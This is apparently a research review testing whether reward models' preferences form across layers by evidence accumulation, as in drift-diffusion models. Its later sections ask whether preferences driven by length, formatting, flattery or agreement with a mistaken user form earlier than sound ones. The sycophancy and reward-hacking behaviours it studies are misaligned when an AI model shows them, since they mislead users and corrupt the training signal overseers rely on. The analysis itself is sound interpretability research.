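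Different methods probably explain part of the disagreement. The earlier study averaged over all of an answer's tokens, many of which may be easy even when the problem is hard. Curth and colleagues looked at one token and controlled the difficulty directly, so their test is more sensitive. Gupta and colleagues also report that easy tokens, such as "the" and punctuation, become predictable at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. That result is harder to interpret, because a lens that predicts "the" by default will be right from the first layer whenever "the" is the correct token.

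Even a clear effect of chain length wouldn't confirm the drift-diffusion model, because a longer chain requires more operations in sequence, whereas in the drift-diffusion model a choice is hard because the evidence barely favours one option. The questions with tempting answers are closer to this kind of difficulty, and they did have later times to decision, though the gap shrank in larger models.

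### What applies to a scalar reward head

Both artefacts can arise in any network. To find out whether a reward model's preference forms in steps, researchers should look at the margins of individual pairs, not at averages or only at which response leads. A simple measure is the largest change at a single layer as a share of the final margin. This share is 100 percent for every pair in the table of steps and 20 percent for margins that grow by 0.8 per layer. With the reward lens, a late rotation can also produce a large share.

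Reward models plausibly inherit the mid-network jumps of the language models they come from, but this is untested. Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on each of their four datasets, and the hard decision layer stayed where it was in seven of the eight cases. But that fine-tuning kept the original output matrix and the multiple-choice format, while reward training replaces the head and changes the task. Skywork, built from Llama-3.1-8B, typically reaches half its margin long after the jumps at layers 15 and 18. Factual questions alone can't show whether information about quality also reaches Skywork's last token around those layers.

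Reward models may also adjust the number of layers they use to the difficulty of the input more than ordinary language models do. Curth and colleagues saw this adjustment most clearly in models they had fine-tuned on the task without trying to preserve general language ability. Reward training is similar because the network no longer has to predict text. But the fine-tuned models were versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, and the task had definite answers, so this too is a conjecture.

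The findings about competing answers apply least well to scalar reward models. In a language model, Springfield and Chicago compete for probability at the same token in the same run. A scalar reward model scores each response in a separate run, so neither can suppress the other. If response A scores 1, 2 and 3 over three layers and response B scores 2, 2.5 and 2, the margin goes from −1 to −0.5 to +1. The change of sign means only that A's score overtook B's, not that the model reversed a decision. An LLM judge that chooses between two responses by letter is a much closer match for the multiple-choice experiments.

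## Do accumulation models fit the trajectories?

The simplest drift-diffusion model does not fit Skywork's trajectories as measured by the reward lens. It predicts that preferences reach half their final strength by about the middle of the network on average, but Skywork's do so about nine-tenths of the way through. More flexible versions can match this average, but so can models without evidence accumulation.

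No published study seems to have fitted an accumulation model to the layers of a reward model. In preference learning, Kaufmann and colleagues and Echenique and colleagues apply drift-diffusion models to human labellers. The closest attempts to model a network's layers are on ordinary language models.

### Matching the terms

| Drift-diffusion model | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Time | Layer number |
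| Evidence arriving at one moment | What one layer adds to the reward margin |
| Accumulated evidence | Reward margin after a given layer |
| Drift rate | Average change in the margin per layer |
| Starting point | Margin at the embedding, usually near zero |
| Non-decision time | Early layers that leave the margin unchanged |
| Noise | None within a run |
| Bound | None |
| Response time | None |

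Treating layers as time has some empirical support. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compared people with the vision model VGGT. People took about 3.2 seconds on the trials they solved fastest and 4.2 seconds on the slowest, and the layer at which VGGT solved a trial had a correlation of 0.80 with these times. That correlation is based on averages over groups of trials, which remove most of the variation between individual trials. After controlling for the model's confidence, the correlation was only 0.16.

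The last three rows of the table are a bigger problem. A forward pass (one run of the network) is deterministic, so the same response always gets the same score. It also goes through every layer, so the margin cannot stop early at a bound. "Noise" can only mean variation between preference pairs, or irregular changes from layer to layer within a pair. Noise explains why people answer the same question differently on different occasions, but a reward model has no such inconsistency.

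Some parameters lose their meaning without a bound. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026), for example, defines the starting point as a fraction of the distance to the bound.

A better match is an experiment in which people see a fixed amount of evidence and then have to answer. Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, model such choices by the sign of the total at the end. If the margin changes by v per layer on average, with an independent random part of standard deviation σ, then after ℓ layers

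share of pairs with a positive margin = Φ(v√ℓ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. On a curated set of pairs, Nadaf found that Skywork preferred the right response 93.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to v√32/σ = 1.51. The simple model then predicts that the margin would already favour the right response in 78 percent of pairs after layer 8 and 86 percent after layer 16. Measuring the accuracy of the reward lens at those layers would test this.

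### A random walk also rises to its endpoint

Chance alone can produce an average margin that rises steadily, as it would if evidence were accumulating. Suppose a margin starts at zero and moves up or down by 1 at each of four layers, depending on a coin toss. Of the 16 possible paths, five end above zero, one at +4 and four at +2. Averaged over those five paths, the margin rises by 0.6 at every layer, from 0.6 after the first to 2.4 after the fourth, even though no step depended on evidence.

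Selecting paths by where they end produces the ramp. For a random walk that reaches x after L layers, the average margin after ℓ layers is (ℓ/L)x. A ramp also appears if researchers flip the sign of each trajectory so that it ends above zero, or divide each trajectory by its final value.

Neuroscientists have encountered a similar problem with brain activity that builds up gradually before a spontaneous movement and looks like preparation. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) discusses evidence that this build-up may reflect random fluctuations that happen to reach a threshold. Averaging only the periods that end in a movement then produces a ramp.

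Nadaf avoids part of the problem by subtracting the score of the response people rejected from the score of the one they preferred. A random walk unrelated to the human labels would then average zero, so a positive average shows that the model tracks the labels. A positive average doesn't show accumulation, because any average that starts at zero and ends above it has to rise somewhere. Only the shape of the rise and the variation around it can help identify the process.

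Plots of the whole hidden state can mislead too, because even a random walk can look orderly in them. Researchers often plot the state's path through thousands of dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in many dimensions has most of its variance in the first few components. The first component accounts for 6/π², or about 61 percent, and the plotted path is a smooth curve.

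### What constant drift predicts

The simplest accumulation model says that the margin changes at layer ℓ by

g(ℓ) = v + σε(ℓ)

where ε(ℓ) has mean zero and variance 1, and is independent across layers and pairs. If the margin starts at zero, adding up the changes gives three predictions:

average margin after ℓ layers = vℓ

variance of the margin across pairs = σ²ℓ

correlation between the margins after layers i and j = √(i/j), for i < j

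So the margin after layer 8 should have a correlation of 0.5 with the final margin of a 32-layer network, and the margin after layer 16 a correlation of 0.71. Other processes leave different patterns:

| Process | Average change per layer | Standard deviation of margins across pairs | Changes at different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant drift with independent noise | Constant | Grows with √ℓ | Uncorrelated |
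| A different constant drift for each pair, no noise | Constant | Grows with ℓ | Perfectly correlated |
| An early preference that every layer enlarges by the same percentage | Grows exponentially | Grows exponentially | Perfectly correlated |
| One jump of the same size in every pair, equally likely at any layer | Constant | Largest halfway through | Weakly negatively correlated |

Three of the four processes have a constant average change, so the average curve cannot distinguish them. The spread and the correlations can.

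Steinemann and colleagues tested such predictions in monkeys. Their main method weighted the recorded neurons so that the combined activity would approximate a straight ramp ending at the monkey's response. A ramp in the average was therefore expected, so they needed other evidence. In 5,927 trials with little or no net motion, they compared the signal at six moments during the first 300 milliseconds of accumulation. The signal's variance rose with time, and the correlations between moments closely followed the predicted pattern, although the comparison included one adjustable parameter for variance that did not come from diffusion.

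The variance test can also fail. In *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, rats had to choose the side with more flashes. The standard deviation of their estimates grew in proportion to the number of flashes, not to its square root as it would with independent noise.

A reward model could produce the same result if each preference pair has its own drift, which is plausible because some pairs have a much clearer winner than others. If these drifts have a standard deviation of s, the variance becomes σ²ℓ + s²ℓ². With σ = 1 and s = 0.2, the independent noise contributes more of the variance before layer 25, and the differences in drift contribute more after it. A standard deviation that grows in proportion to depth wouldn't rule out constant drift within each pair, so researchers would have to estimate both terms.

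### Testing the prediction on Skywork

Constant drift also predicts a crystallisation depth of 0.5, because a margin that grows by the same amount at every layer reaches half its final value halfway through the layers. Skywork's average crystallisation depths are between 0.90 and 0.93.

Noise cannot close this gap. If the changes at different layers are independent and follow the same distribution, any sequence of changes is as likely as its reverse. Suppose a trajectory over 32 layers first reaches half its final value at layer 20. It was still below half after layer 19, so more than half of the total change came in the last 13 layers, and the reversed trajectory passes the halfway mark by layer 13. For any trajectory, the halfway layers of the original and its reverse add up to at most 33, so the average halfway layer is at most 16.5, a depth of 0.52. This remains true if each preference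 pair has its own drift. ArmoRM's averages of 0.64 to 0.78 also exceed this limit, though its lens readings are much less reliable.

Changing the starting point doesn't help either. With constant drift, a depth of 0.9 would require the margin to start at minus four times its final value. For safety pairs in Skywork, whose final margins average 9.4 points, that would be about −38, but the margin starts near zero.

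Two other changes do work. The first is to add a delay, the counterpart of non-decision time. If the margin stays at zero until a depth of 0.8 and then grows evenly, it reaches half its final value at 0.9. All the accumulation would then happen in the last six or seven layers. The second is to make the margin grow faster as it gets larger, as in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model with a positive λ. With a λ of 0.22 per layer, or growth of about 24 percent, the margin also reaches half its final value at a depth of 0.9.

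These two explanations predict different margins before the halfway point. After layer 26, the average margin would be 6 percent of its final value with the delay and 27 percent with self-reinforcing growth. For Skywork's helpfulness pairs, whose final margin averages 6.4 points, those percentages correspond to 0.4 and 1.7 points. If the margins at that layer had a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over 200 pairs would have a standard error of 0.28, so an existing benchmark would be large enough to distinguish the two explanations.

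These results cover only the reward direction, w. A preference could accumulate steadily in other directions and appear in the reward lens only when late layers rotate it onto w. The results are therefore fairly firm evidence that the score doesn't develop by constant drift along w, but much weaker evidence about how the model evaluates a response.

### Stochastic models of hidden states

The closest published fit to a network's layers treats the whole hidden state as a moving particle. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces and recorded the last token's state after each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium. They approximated each layer's effect by a rotation and a stretch, calculated from the whole collection of states, and treated the remaining error as random:

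state after layer t + τ = (rotation and stretch) × state after layer t + noise

The noise was approximately normal with mean zero. Simulations of a continuous version of this equation reproduced the distribution of real states well. The equation did not fit GPT-2 with random weights, so the pattern depends on training.

Sarfati and colleagues emphasise that the real trajectories are deterministic. The noise in their model is the part of each layer's effect that the linear approximation misses, so it doesn't represent uncertainty within the network.

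Its variance also differs from that of a diffusion because it grows exponentially with depth, by a factor of e^0.18 per layer in GPT-2 Medium and e^0.27 in Llama 2 7B. In the 32-layer Llama model, the standard deviation therefore grows by 14 percent per layer. If a reward margin grew at the same rate, a preference settled in the first layer would have a crystallisation depth of about 0.84 even if later layers added no evidence.

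The size of the errors gives a stronger reason to doubt that noise accumulates in these states. If each layer added new noise, predicting a state from ten layers earlier should be much harder than predicting it from one layer earlier. At GPT-2 Medium's growth rate, the variance of the one-layer error should be at most about a fifth of that of the ten-layer error. Sarfati and colleagues found that the variance depended only on the layer they were predicting, regardless of how far back they started. Their linear rule probably captures how the distribution of states changes as a whole but does little to predict the path of an individual text. If so, the good match between simulated and real distributions is not evidence that individual trajectories accumulate anything.

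The last layer is also an exception in three of the newer models tested, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models, where the prediction error was much larger than expected. A single rule for all layers may therefore fail near the output, where most of Skywork's margin appears.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, treated each sentence of a language model's written reasoning as one time step. They recorded the final-layer state after each one, collecting about 40,000 transitions from 9,800 reasoning chains. One linear rule explained 51 percent of the variance in the next state. Its errors fell into several clusters, so a model with a single drift and noise term did not fit. A model that switched between four regimes, each with its own drift and noise, explained 68 percent of the variance on new chains.

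Carson and Reisizadeh call their model a drift-diffusion system, but it has no competing options and no decision bound. Its drift describes where the state tends to move, not how strongly the evidence favours an answer. They also discarded the smallest transitions to reduce jitter, which may make the process look more abrupt than it is.

An earlier version of Rana's *The Shape of Wisdom* used terms closer to those of decision models. It followed 3,000 multiple-choice questions through three language models, giving 9,000 trajectories. At each layer it recorded the answer's margin, the change in that margin at the next layer (called drift in Rana's code), and the distance from a flip (the size of the margin). It classified trajectories as stable or unstable by their last eight layers, and the largest group was correct but unstable. The current version, from October 2026, replaces this analysis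 with the answer centroids described earlier.

The "boundary" in that earlier version is the point where the margin equals zero and the preferred answer changes. A trajectory can cross it repeatedly, whereas the drift-diffusion process ends when it reaches a bound away from zero. Rana's three quantities are useful for describing a trajectory, but any sequence of margins has them, so measuring them doesn't test whether evidence accumulates.

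Accumulation with constant drift also predicts that, given the current margin and the layer, the path that led there should not improve a forecast of the final margin, even if each pair has its own drift. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) reports a similar result for classifiers that detect unsafe prompts from a language model's layers. Giving the classifiers layer-to-layer changes as well as the margins barely improved overall accuracy, though it corrected some individual cases. But those classifiers predicted a safety label from margins at many layers, so the result is only loosely related to forecasting a reward.

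### Are tokens a better clock than layers?

In experiments on human decisions, new evidence keeps arriving while the person decides, whereas a reward model has the whole response from the first layer onwards and later layers only process it further. New information does arrive from one token to the next, however.

Applying the reward head at every token gives a running score. The final score is the first score plus all the later changes, just as the margin is the sum of what the layers add. As before, this is true of any sequence of numbers. Developers normally train the head only on the last token, so the earlier scores need not be meaningful.

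In practice, a standard reward model's scores partway through a response are of little use for predicting which response is better. For *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained scalar reward models on the Skywork preference data. Standard models chose the better of two complete responses 84 to 94 percent of the time, but only 48 to 60 percent of the time when Nikulkov compared their scores halfway through each response.

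Nikulkov then added two penalties to the usual loss. One penalises the difference between each token's score and the final score, and the other penalises the difference between neighbouring scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the language model that Skywork is also built on, the results were:

| Measure | Standard training | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete responses | 92.6% | 92.5% |
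| Accuracy halfway through | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Mean squared change per token | 9.18 | 0.06 |
| Mean squared distance from the final score | 13.62 | 1.22 |

The last two rows allow a rough test of accumulation. In a random walk over 200 tokens, the mean squared distance from the final value is about 100 times the mean squared step, because the steps add up. Under standard training, the ratio is only 1.5. The scores jump from token to token without building up, which is very hard to reconcile with a running total. With the penalties, the ratio is about 20, so the changes persist much longer.

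In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The retrained model's score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as correct numbers followed, while the standard model's scores were noisy throughout. Smoother scores are expected, since the retraining penalises jumps. The retrained model's higher accuracy halfway through a response is more informative, although the model may be recognising a style that usually wins as well as judging the content so far.

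The penalties push each score toward the expected final score given the text so far. A sequence of scores that equal this expectation is a martingale, meaning that its next change is zero on average. This is compatible with drift because the expected score rises for responses that turn out to be good and falls for those that turn out to be bad, and these changes cancel out over all responses. Nikulkov tested the scores and found that they only approximate a martingale.

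A standard reward model might still keep a running evaluation in directions that its head doesn't read before the last token. Studies of how language models combine evidence give some reason to doubt this. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven language models one letter per turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The standard condition used 40 letters, and the two counts differed by about four. Keeping a running difference between the counts solves the task perfectly.

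Xue and colleagues then estimated how much each position influenced the answer:

preference for A over B = b + Σ w(i)x(i)

Here x(i) is +1 if letter i is A, −1 if it is B and 0 otherwise. A perfect counter gives every position the same weight w(i). When the models answered directly, they performed close to guessing, and the last letters had much more weight than the rest while the middle ones had very little. When the models could reason in writing first, the weights became nearly equal. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went back over the letters and wrote down intermediate counts, so the running total was in the text.

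A scalar reward model scores a response without writing anything first, so it is closer to the direct condition. But the reward model has been trained for its task, while those language models had not been trained to count letters. Weights that favour late evidence also don't prove that a model uses a leaky accumulator, because the last token can attend directly to any earlier one. Xue and colleagues caution that the weights describe behaviour, not a mechanism.

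Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) included a model with a reward model's architecture in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They asked models for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true after each of up to 16 experimental results. The weight of each result is the change it causes in the log odds, as in Wald's test. For example, a result that raises the probability from 50 to 80 percent has a weight of log 4, about 1.39.

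Igoe and colleagues found that models generally adjusted their probabilities in the right direction but often by too much, and that the order of the results affected those probabilities. A sum of fixed weights would not depend on order. Training on the task improved the probabilities considerably, and the model built like a reward model was the best at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. So the architecture can combine evidence well. However, adding a result means running the network again on a longer prompt, and a good final probability doesn't show how the network computed it.

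Tokens are a better time axis than layers for studying how evidence in a response affects its score, because researchers can control what evidence appears and when. They are less suitable for tracking a preference between two responses, since the responses have different lengths and their tokens don't correspond. Layers give both responses a common scale, but researchers can't choose what evidence arrives at each layer.

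### How to compare the models fairly

A good fit to one accumulation model is weak evidence of accumulation unless other models fit worse. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2020) showed that strategies without accumulation can produce much of the behaviour that researchers had taken as evidence for it. For example, an observer might wait for one extreme piece of evidence and ignore the rest, or use only the evidence from a single random moment.

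Hyafil and colleagues tested these alternatives on two monkeys, which made more than 105,000 choices about sequences of seven motion samples. In 3,696 trials, the largest single sample pointed one way and the total pointed the other. The monkeys followed the total in more than half of these trials, which favours accumulation over waiting for an extreme sample.

This test is informative when applied to the response a reward model scores, but not to the model's layers, because the final score equals the sum of the layers' contributions by construction and so always follows the total. Researchers could write answers with one serious error and several small merits, vary their positions, and check whether the score follows their combined weight or the most striking one.

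For layers, the comparison should include at least the four processes in the earlier table, the delayed version, and self-reinforcing growth. Each model should predict the next change in a pair's margin from the earlier ones, because predicting the whole curve is too easy once the endpoint is known. Researchers should fit the models on some prompts and test them on others. The 32 margins from one pair are not independent, so researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole pairs.

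The choice of readout can also produce a false result, so a model that fits under only one readout may describe the readout more than the network. If later layers keep all the information that earlier ones had, a tuned readout's changes from layer to layer are uncorrelated whether or not the network is accumulating evidence, because each change contains only what the earlier layers could not predict. Uncorrelated changes are therefore evidence for accumulation under the reward lens but not under a tuned readout.

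Researchers can measure drift and noise in a reward model directly in reward points, because the margin is visible at every layer. For people, they have to choose the units of evidence arbitrarily, as *CogFormer* (2026) does by fixing the noise at 1. Reward points differ between models, but the ratio of drift to noise, v/σ, doesn't depend on the units, so researchers can compare it across models.

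Before fitting real trajectories, researchers should simulate each process with known parameters, using the same number of layers and pairs, and check that the fitting procedure identifies the right process and recovers its parameters. This matters most for the delayed version, which has only six or seven layers in which to accumulate, because a noisy ramp and a jump can look almost the same over so few layers.

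## Do hacked preferences form earlier than sound ones?

Nobody seems to have compared the trajectories of hacked and sound preferences in a scalar reward model, so we don't know whether hacked preferences form earlier. Experiments on image classifiers and on one process reward model make it plausible that they do. Some experiments on LLM judges seem to suggest the opposite, but less clearly than at first glance.

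The early-shortcut hypothesis holds that length, formatting and similar features are easy to compute, so a preference based on them settles before the network has computed which answer is correct. Some language models show a similar pattern when Chicago takes an early lead over Springfield. The late-override hypothesis holds that by the middle layers the network has computed which response is better, but a surface bias reverses the preference near the output.

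Suppose a reward model with 32 layers compares the two answers to the egg problem. The padding adds 5 points and the wrong total subtracts 3, so the long wrong response wins by 2. Under the early shortcut, the padding counts from layer 8 and the error from layer 24, so the long response leads from layer 8 onwards and the crystallisation depth is 0.25. Under the late override, the error counts from layer 8 and the padding from layer 24, so the long response trails from layer 8 until it takes the lead at layer 24, a depth of 0.75. A sound preference between "Nine." and "Eight." depends only on the error, so its depth is 0.75 under the early shortcut and 0.25 under the late override.

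Both hypotheses could be wrong, because padding and correctness might affect the score at the same layers. Skywork's preferences crystallise late in every category, including verbosity, which would fit this explanation, but Nadaf's averages don't separate hacked choices from sound ones.

### Shortcuts in image classifiers

The early-shortcut hypothesis comes from research on image classifiers. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced a measure called prediction depth. To compute it for a new image, they took the most common class, at each layer, among the 30 training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this class always matches the network's final answer.

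Baldock and colleagues found that predictions with a low depth were more often correct, had larger margins and were more consistent when they retrained the network. However, networks repeatedly gave some images the same wrong class at a low depth. Most early predictions form early because the example is easy, so an early preference alone would be a poor warning sign of hacking.

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) used prediction depth to study spurious features, which go with the right label in the training data but not elsewhere. Their network relied on a spurious feature only when it was easier than the real one. They placed one picture above another. The lower picture defined the class, but in training the upper one also predicted it perfectly. When the lower picture showed clothing (mean prediction depth 3.9) and the upper one an easier handwritten digit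 (2.2), accuracy fell to 51 percent without the digit, no better than guessing. When the upper picture was a harder one of a car or an aeroplane (6.8), accuracy without it stayed at 99 percent.

In another experiment, Murali and colleagues added a white patch to images of Japanese characters, whose position revealed the class. The mean prediction depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06, and the network then recognised only about 8 percent of characters without a patch. A more realistic case involved chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of whom had a drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. The mean depth was 53 when all the sick patients had a drain and 75 when none did. This comparison is less controlled than the one with the patch, because patients with and without drains may differ in other ways.

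These results support the idea that networks can use simple features early. But the classifier never needs to learn the shapes of the characters, because the patch predicts the class perfectly, whereas a reward model still gains from learning about quality, since length predicts human preferences only loosely. In a hacked preference, padding therefore has to outweigh what the model has learned about quality, and the depth at which this happens depends on how the model processes both padding and quality.

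Deeper networks also seem more prone to shortcuts. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that nonlinear models are more biased towards easily available features than linear ones, and that adding layers amplifies this bias. This finding concerns the number of layers, though, and doesn't show which layers cause the bias.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much different layers contribute to a shortcut by training some blocks of layers on images with the shortcut and others on images without it. Suppose a network trained only on clean images gets 10 percent of clean test images wrong, and a network trained only on images with the shortcut gets 40 percent of them wrong. If a network with clean-trained early layers and shortcut-trained late layers gets 25 percent wrong, training the early layers on clean images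 has prevented half of the 30-point increase.

In real networks, no single block accounted for the whole increase. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and late layers mostly by losing the features that define the class. A network can therefore encode a shortcut early while part of the harm arises in later layers, so neither hypothesis is fully right. Where the increase occurred also varied a lot between datasets and architectures, so there is little reason to expect it at a fixed depth in reward models.

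### An early signal in a process reward model

The evidence for an early shortcut that comes closest to reward models is in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026). The study used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model with 28 layers, to guide seven language models through mathematics problems. At each step, the language model wrote five possible continuations and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This raised the accuracy of ordinary mathematical models by up to 75 percent in relative terms. It didn't help reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, and in some cases it lowered their accuracy by up to 14 percent.

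To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues collected 12,000 steps from each language model and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the reward model's score. These probes work like tuned readouts. On steps from ordinary models, the probes explained almost none of the variance in the score in early layers, and R² peaked only in the second half of the network. On steps from reasoning models, R² was above 0.6 by the second layer and kept rising in later layers. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the reward model scores reasoning models' steps by shallow pattern matching.

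They then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 15 to look for features that were much more active on text from reasoning models. Of the 50 they found, 40 responded to details of presentation, such as whitespace and special characters, and 10 responded to mathematical content or the way mathematical arguments are written.

A reward model could produce the early probe results without committing to a score early. Suppose its score is the sum of a formatting part, which it computes by layer 2, and an independent content part, which it computes at layer 20. On text from reasoning models, the formatting part has a variance of 1 and the content part a variance of 0.5, so a probe at layer 2 reaches an R² of 1/1.5, or 0.67. On ordinary solutions, which all look much alike, the formatting part has a variance of only 0.02, so R² at layer 2 is 0.02/0.52, or 0.04. This invented model does the same calculation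 on both kinds of text and finishes its score only at layer 20, yet it produces the contrast that Dontsov and colleagues found.

Formatting might not affect the score. As in the earlier example of length and completeness, a probe can predict the score from something the model ignores, such as the word "Wait" that a reasoning model may write after a mistake. One could test this by changing the wording and line breaks but not the mathematics, and checking whether the scores change.

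The 50 features don't close this gap. Dontsov and colleagues selected them because they distinguish two kinds of text, not for their effect on the score. Such a search will find formatting if the two kinds look different. Layer 15 is also far from layer 2. Setting these features to zero and scoring the same steps again would be a better test of whether the reward model relies on them.

Dontsov and colleagues also did not compare sound preferences with hacked ones. Their probes predict scores across all steps, so part of the probes' success could come from differences between problems, or between the beginning and end of a solution. A preference depends on how the five continuations of the same step differ. One could repeat the analysis on those differences, separately for cases where the reward model chose a good continuation and cases where it chose a bad one. They also acknowledge that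 they studied only one reward model and three reasoning models. Their result makes an early formatting shortcut plausible enough to test, but it is weak evidence that one exists.

### Judges with better activations than verdicts

The main support for the late-override hypothesis comes from Mukherjee and Sitaram's work on LLM judges. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the judges' verdicts were right 46 percent of the time, while probes on their activations were right 85 percent of the time, or 69 percent without surface features. The judges' median accuracy on the easy part of the benchmark was 89 percent, so they were not simply weak. On a subset of adversarial pairs where length favoured neither answer, the probes were right 68 percent of the time and the verdicts 48 percent.

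The probes' advantage was largest on benchmarks where length alone predicted the human labels well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight benchmarks. This is weak evidence that a length bias hides good judgements, because the probes can learn to use length too, so the correlation would appear even if the activations held no information about quality. The results with surface features removed are much better evidence.

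Some of Mukherjee and Sitaram's other findings are evidence against a simple override, in which a judge first favours the better answer and then reverses its verdict. If that happened, the logit lens should show the right verdict at some earlier layer, but on adversarial pairs it showed the wrong one at every layer. The information about quality must therefore be encoded in a form that the judge's output matrix doesn't decode, so it may never have become a verdict that a bias could reverse.

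They also removed the length bias directly by projecting out a direction in the residual stream that represents length. This changed their measure of the bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with the human labels stayed the same. If the length bias had been overriding correct verdicts, removing it should have increased agreement. The test isn't conclusive, because the worse answers in LLMBar may also be attractive for reasons other than length, and the intervention slightly overcorrected. Still, it suggests that many of these judges' errors come from a failure to use information about quality, whether or not length bias also contributes.

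If a judge still chooses wrongly after the padding is removed, its fault is something other than a hacked preference. The gap between the middle layers and the final scores of scalar reward models is similarly ambiguous, because a better reading from a middle layer doesn't show that a bias entered later.

### Directions for different biases

Judges seem to process different biases differently. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced part of the preference for answers in a particular position to a small set of attention heads. Removing those heads reduced the bias by 33 to 54 percent, compared with about 3 percent for random heads. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark reduced it by 51 percent on others. Length bias lay along a direction in the residual stream.

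In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven biases in judges that score a single answer from 1 to 10. They changed only the framing of each answer, for example by adding a note that 87 percent of reviewers had found it unhelpful. Such notes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 1.56 points on average. A statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised them by about 0.8.

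For each bias, Xu and colleagues estimated the direction in which the cue moved the state at the last token. Adding this direction to the state for an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the state for a biased answer brought the score back towards normal. Random vectors of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias had 40 to 50 percent of the effect, so the biases partly share a representation.

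Xu and colleagues made these interventions at layers ranging from layer 7, for a negative version of the revision statement, to layer 31, for the note about dissatisfied reviewers. The layers differ widely even though both cues are short added statements. The researchers chose the layer where biased and unaltered answers were easiest to tell apart, but the cue may begin to affect the score well before or after that layer.

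Xu and colleagues also found that two measures of how clearly biased answers stand apart rose steadily through the network, but an ordinary classifier's accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. They suggest that early layers register the words of the cue and later layers turn them into a cleaner bias direction. They did not track answer quality in the same way, so their results can't show whether bias or quality comes first.

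Fein and colleagues tested which biases a simple correction can remove from scalar reward models. For length bias, they subtracted the average final-layer state for concise correct answers from the average for padded ones, then projected the resulting direction out of the state before the reward head. In the older DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

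The same method reduced biases against hedged answers and in favour of answers in particular positions. It failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong either reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks. Fein and colleagues also consider a preference for particular language models' writing styles too complex to correct this way. By the last layer, then, length is largely separable from quality, but agreement is not. However, Fein and colleagues examined only that layer, and a separable direction there could have originated at any depth.

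Nadaf's library also includes bias probes. These indicated that Skywork penalises length, confidence, formatting and flattery, but they used only one to three pairs per bias, and Nadaf warns that such small samples are unreliable. Nadaf's concept directions don't isolate individual biases. Adding the direction for confidence raised Skywork's score, but so did the direction for hedging, which is roughly the opposite of confidence.

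### Sycophancy and the use of context

Sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user even when the user is wrong, is the best-studied bias for which researchers have proposed a late override. Fein and colleagues tested five scalar reward models, using questions for which the model being tested gave its highest score to the correct answer. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The suggestion caused these changes, so they are clear cases of hacked preferences.

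They don't show that the correct preference forms first and is then overridden. The suggestion is in the prompt, so the network can use it from the first layer.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) follows this process through the layers of ordinary language models. In the early and middle layers, adding a user's opinion to the prompt barely changed the output distribution. Around layers 16 to 19, the model's preference moved towards the user's wrong answer if the prompt contained an opinion, and towards the right answer otherwise. The paper calls this a gradual override, but also reports that with an opinion present the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". If so, there was no earlier preference to override. The sycophantic and the sound preference both form at the layers where the model chooses its answer, and the opinion changes which one forms.

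This would make sense if sycophancy uses the same mechanisms as the normal use of context. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models treat a user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. When a supposedly reliable source in the prompt contradicts the user, models more often agree with the source. The paper also warns that reducing sycophancy may make models less responsive to context in general. Fein and colleagues found a similar trade-off in reward models, which is some reason to think that agreement with the user and legitimate use of the prompt are entangled there too.

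In reasoning models, sycophancy also builds up as the model writes. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that probes for sycophancy were 55 to 68 percent accurate at the end of the prompt and 73 to 78 percent accurate at the sentence where the model's agreement takes hold. The paper concludes from the lower figures that the bias is not already present in the prompt's activations. That seems too strong, because 68 percent is well above the 50 percent expected by chance. A scalar reward model writes no reasoning before it gives a score, so any similar buildup would have to happen within its layers.

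### Why biases could follow different courses

Whether hacked preferences form earlier than sound ones probably depends on the feature behind them, because different features require different computations. The network can detect a heading or a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" from a few neighbouring tokens. To measure length, it has to count in some way. To detect agreement, it has to represent the meaning of the user's claim and compare it with the response, which probably takes as many layers as checking a simple fact. The style of a particular language model is a pattern spread over the whole response. If hacked preferences form as soon as the network can compute the feature, those based on formatting should form first and those based on agreement much later.

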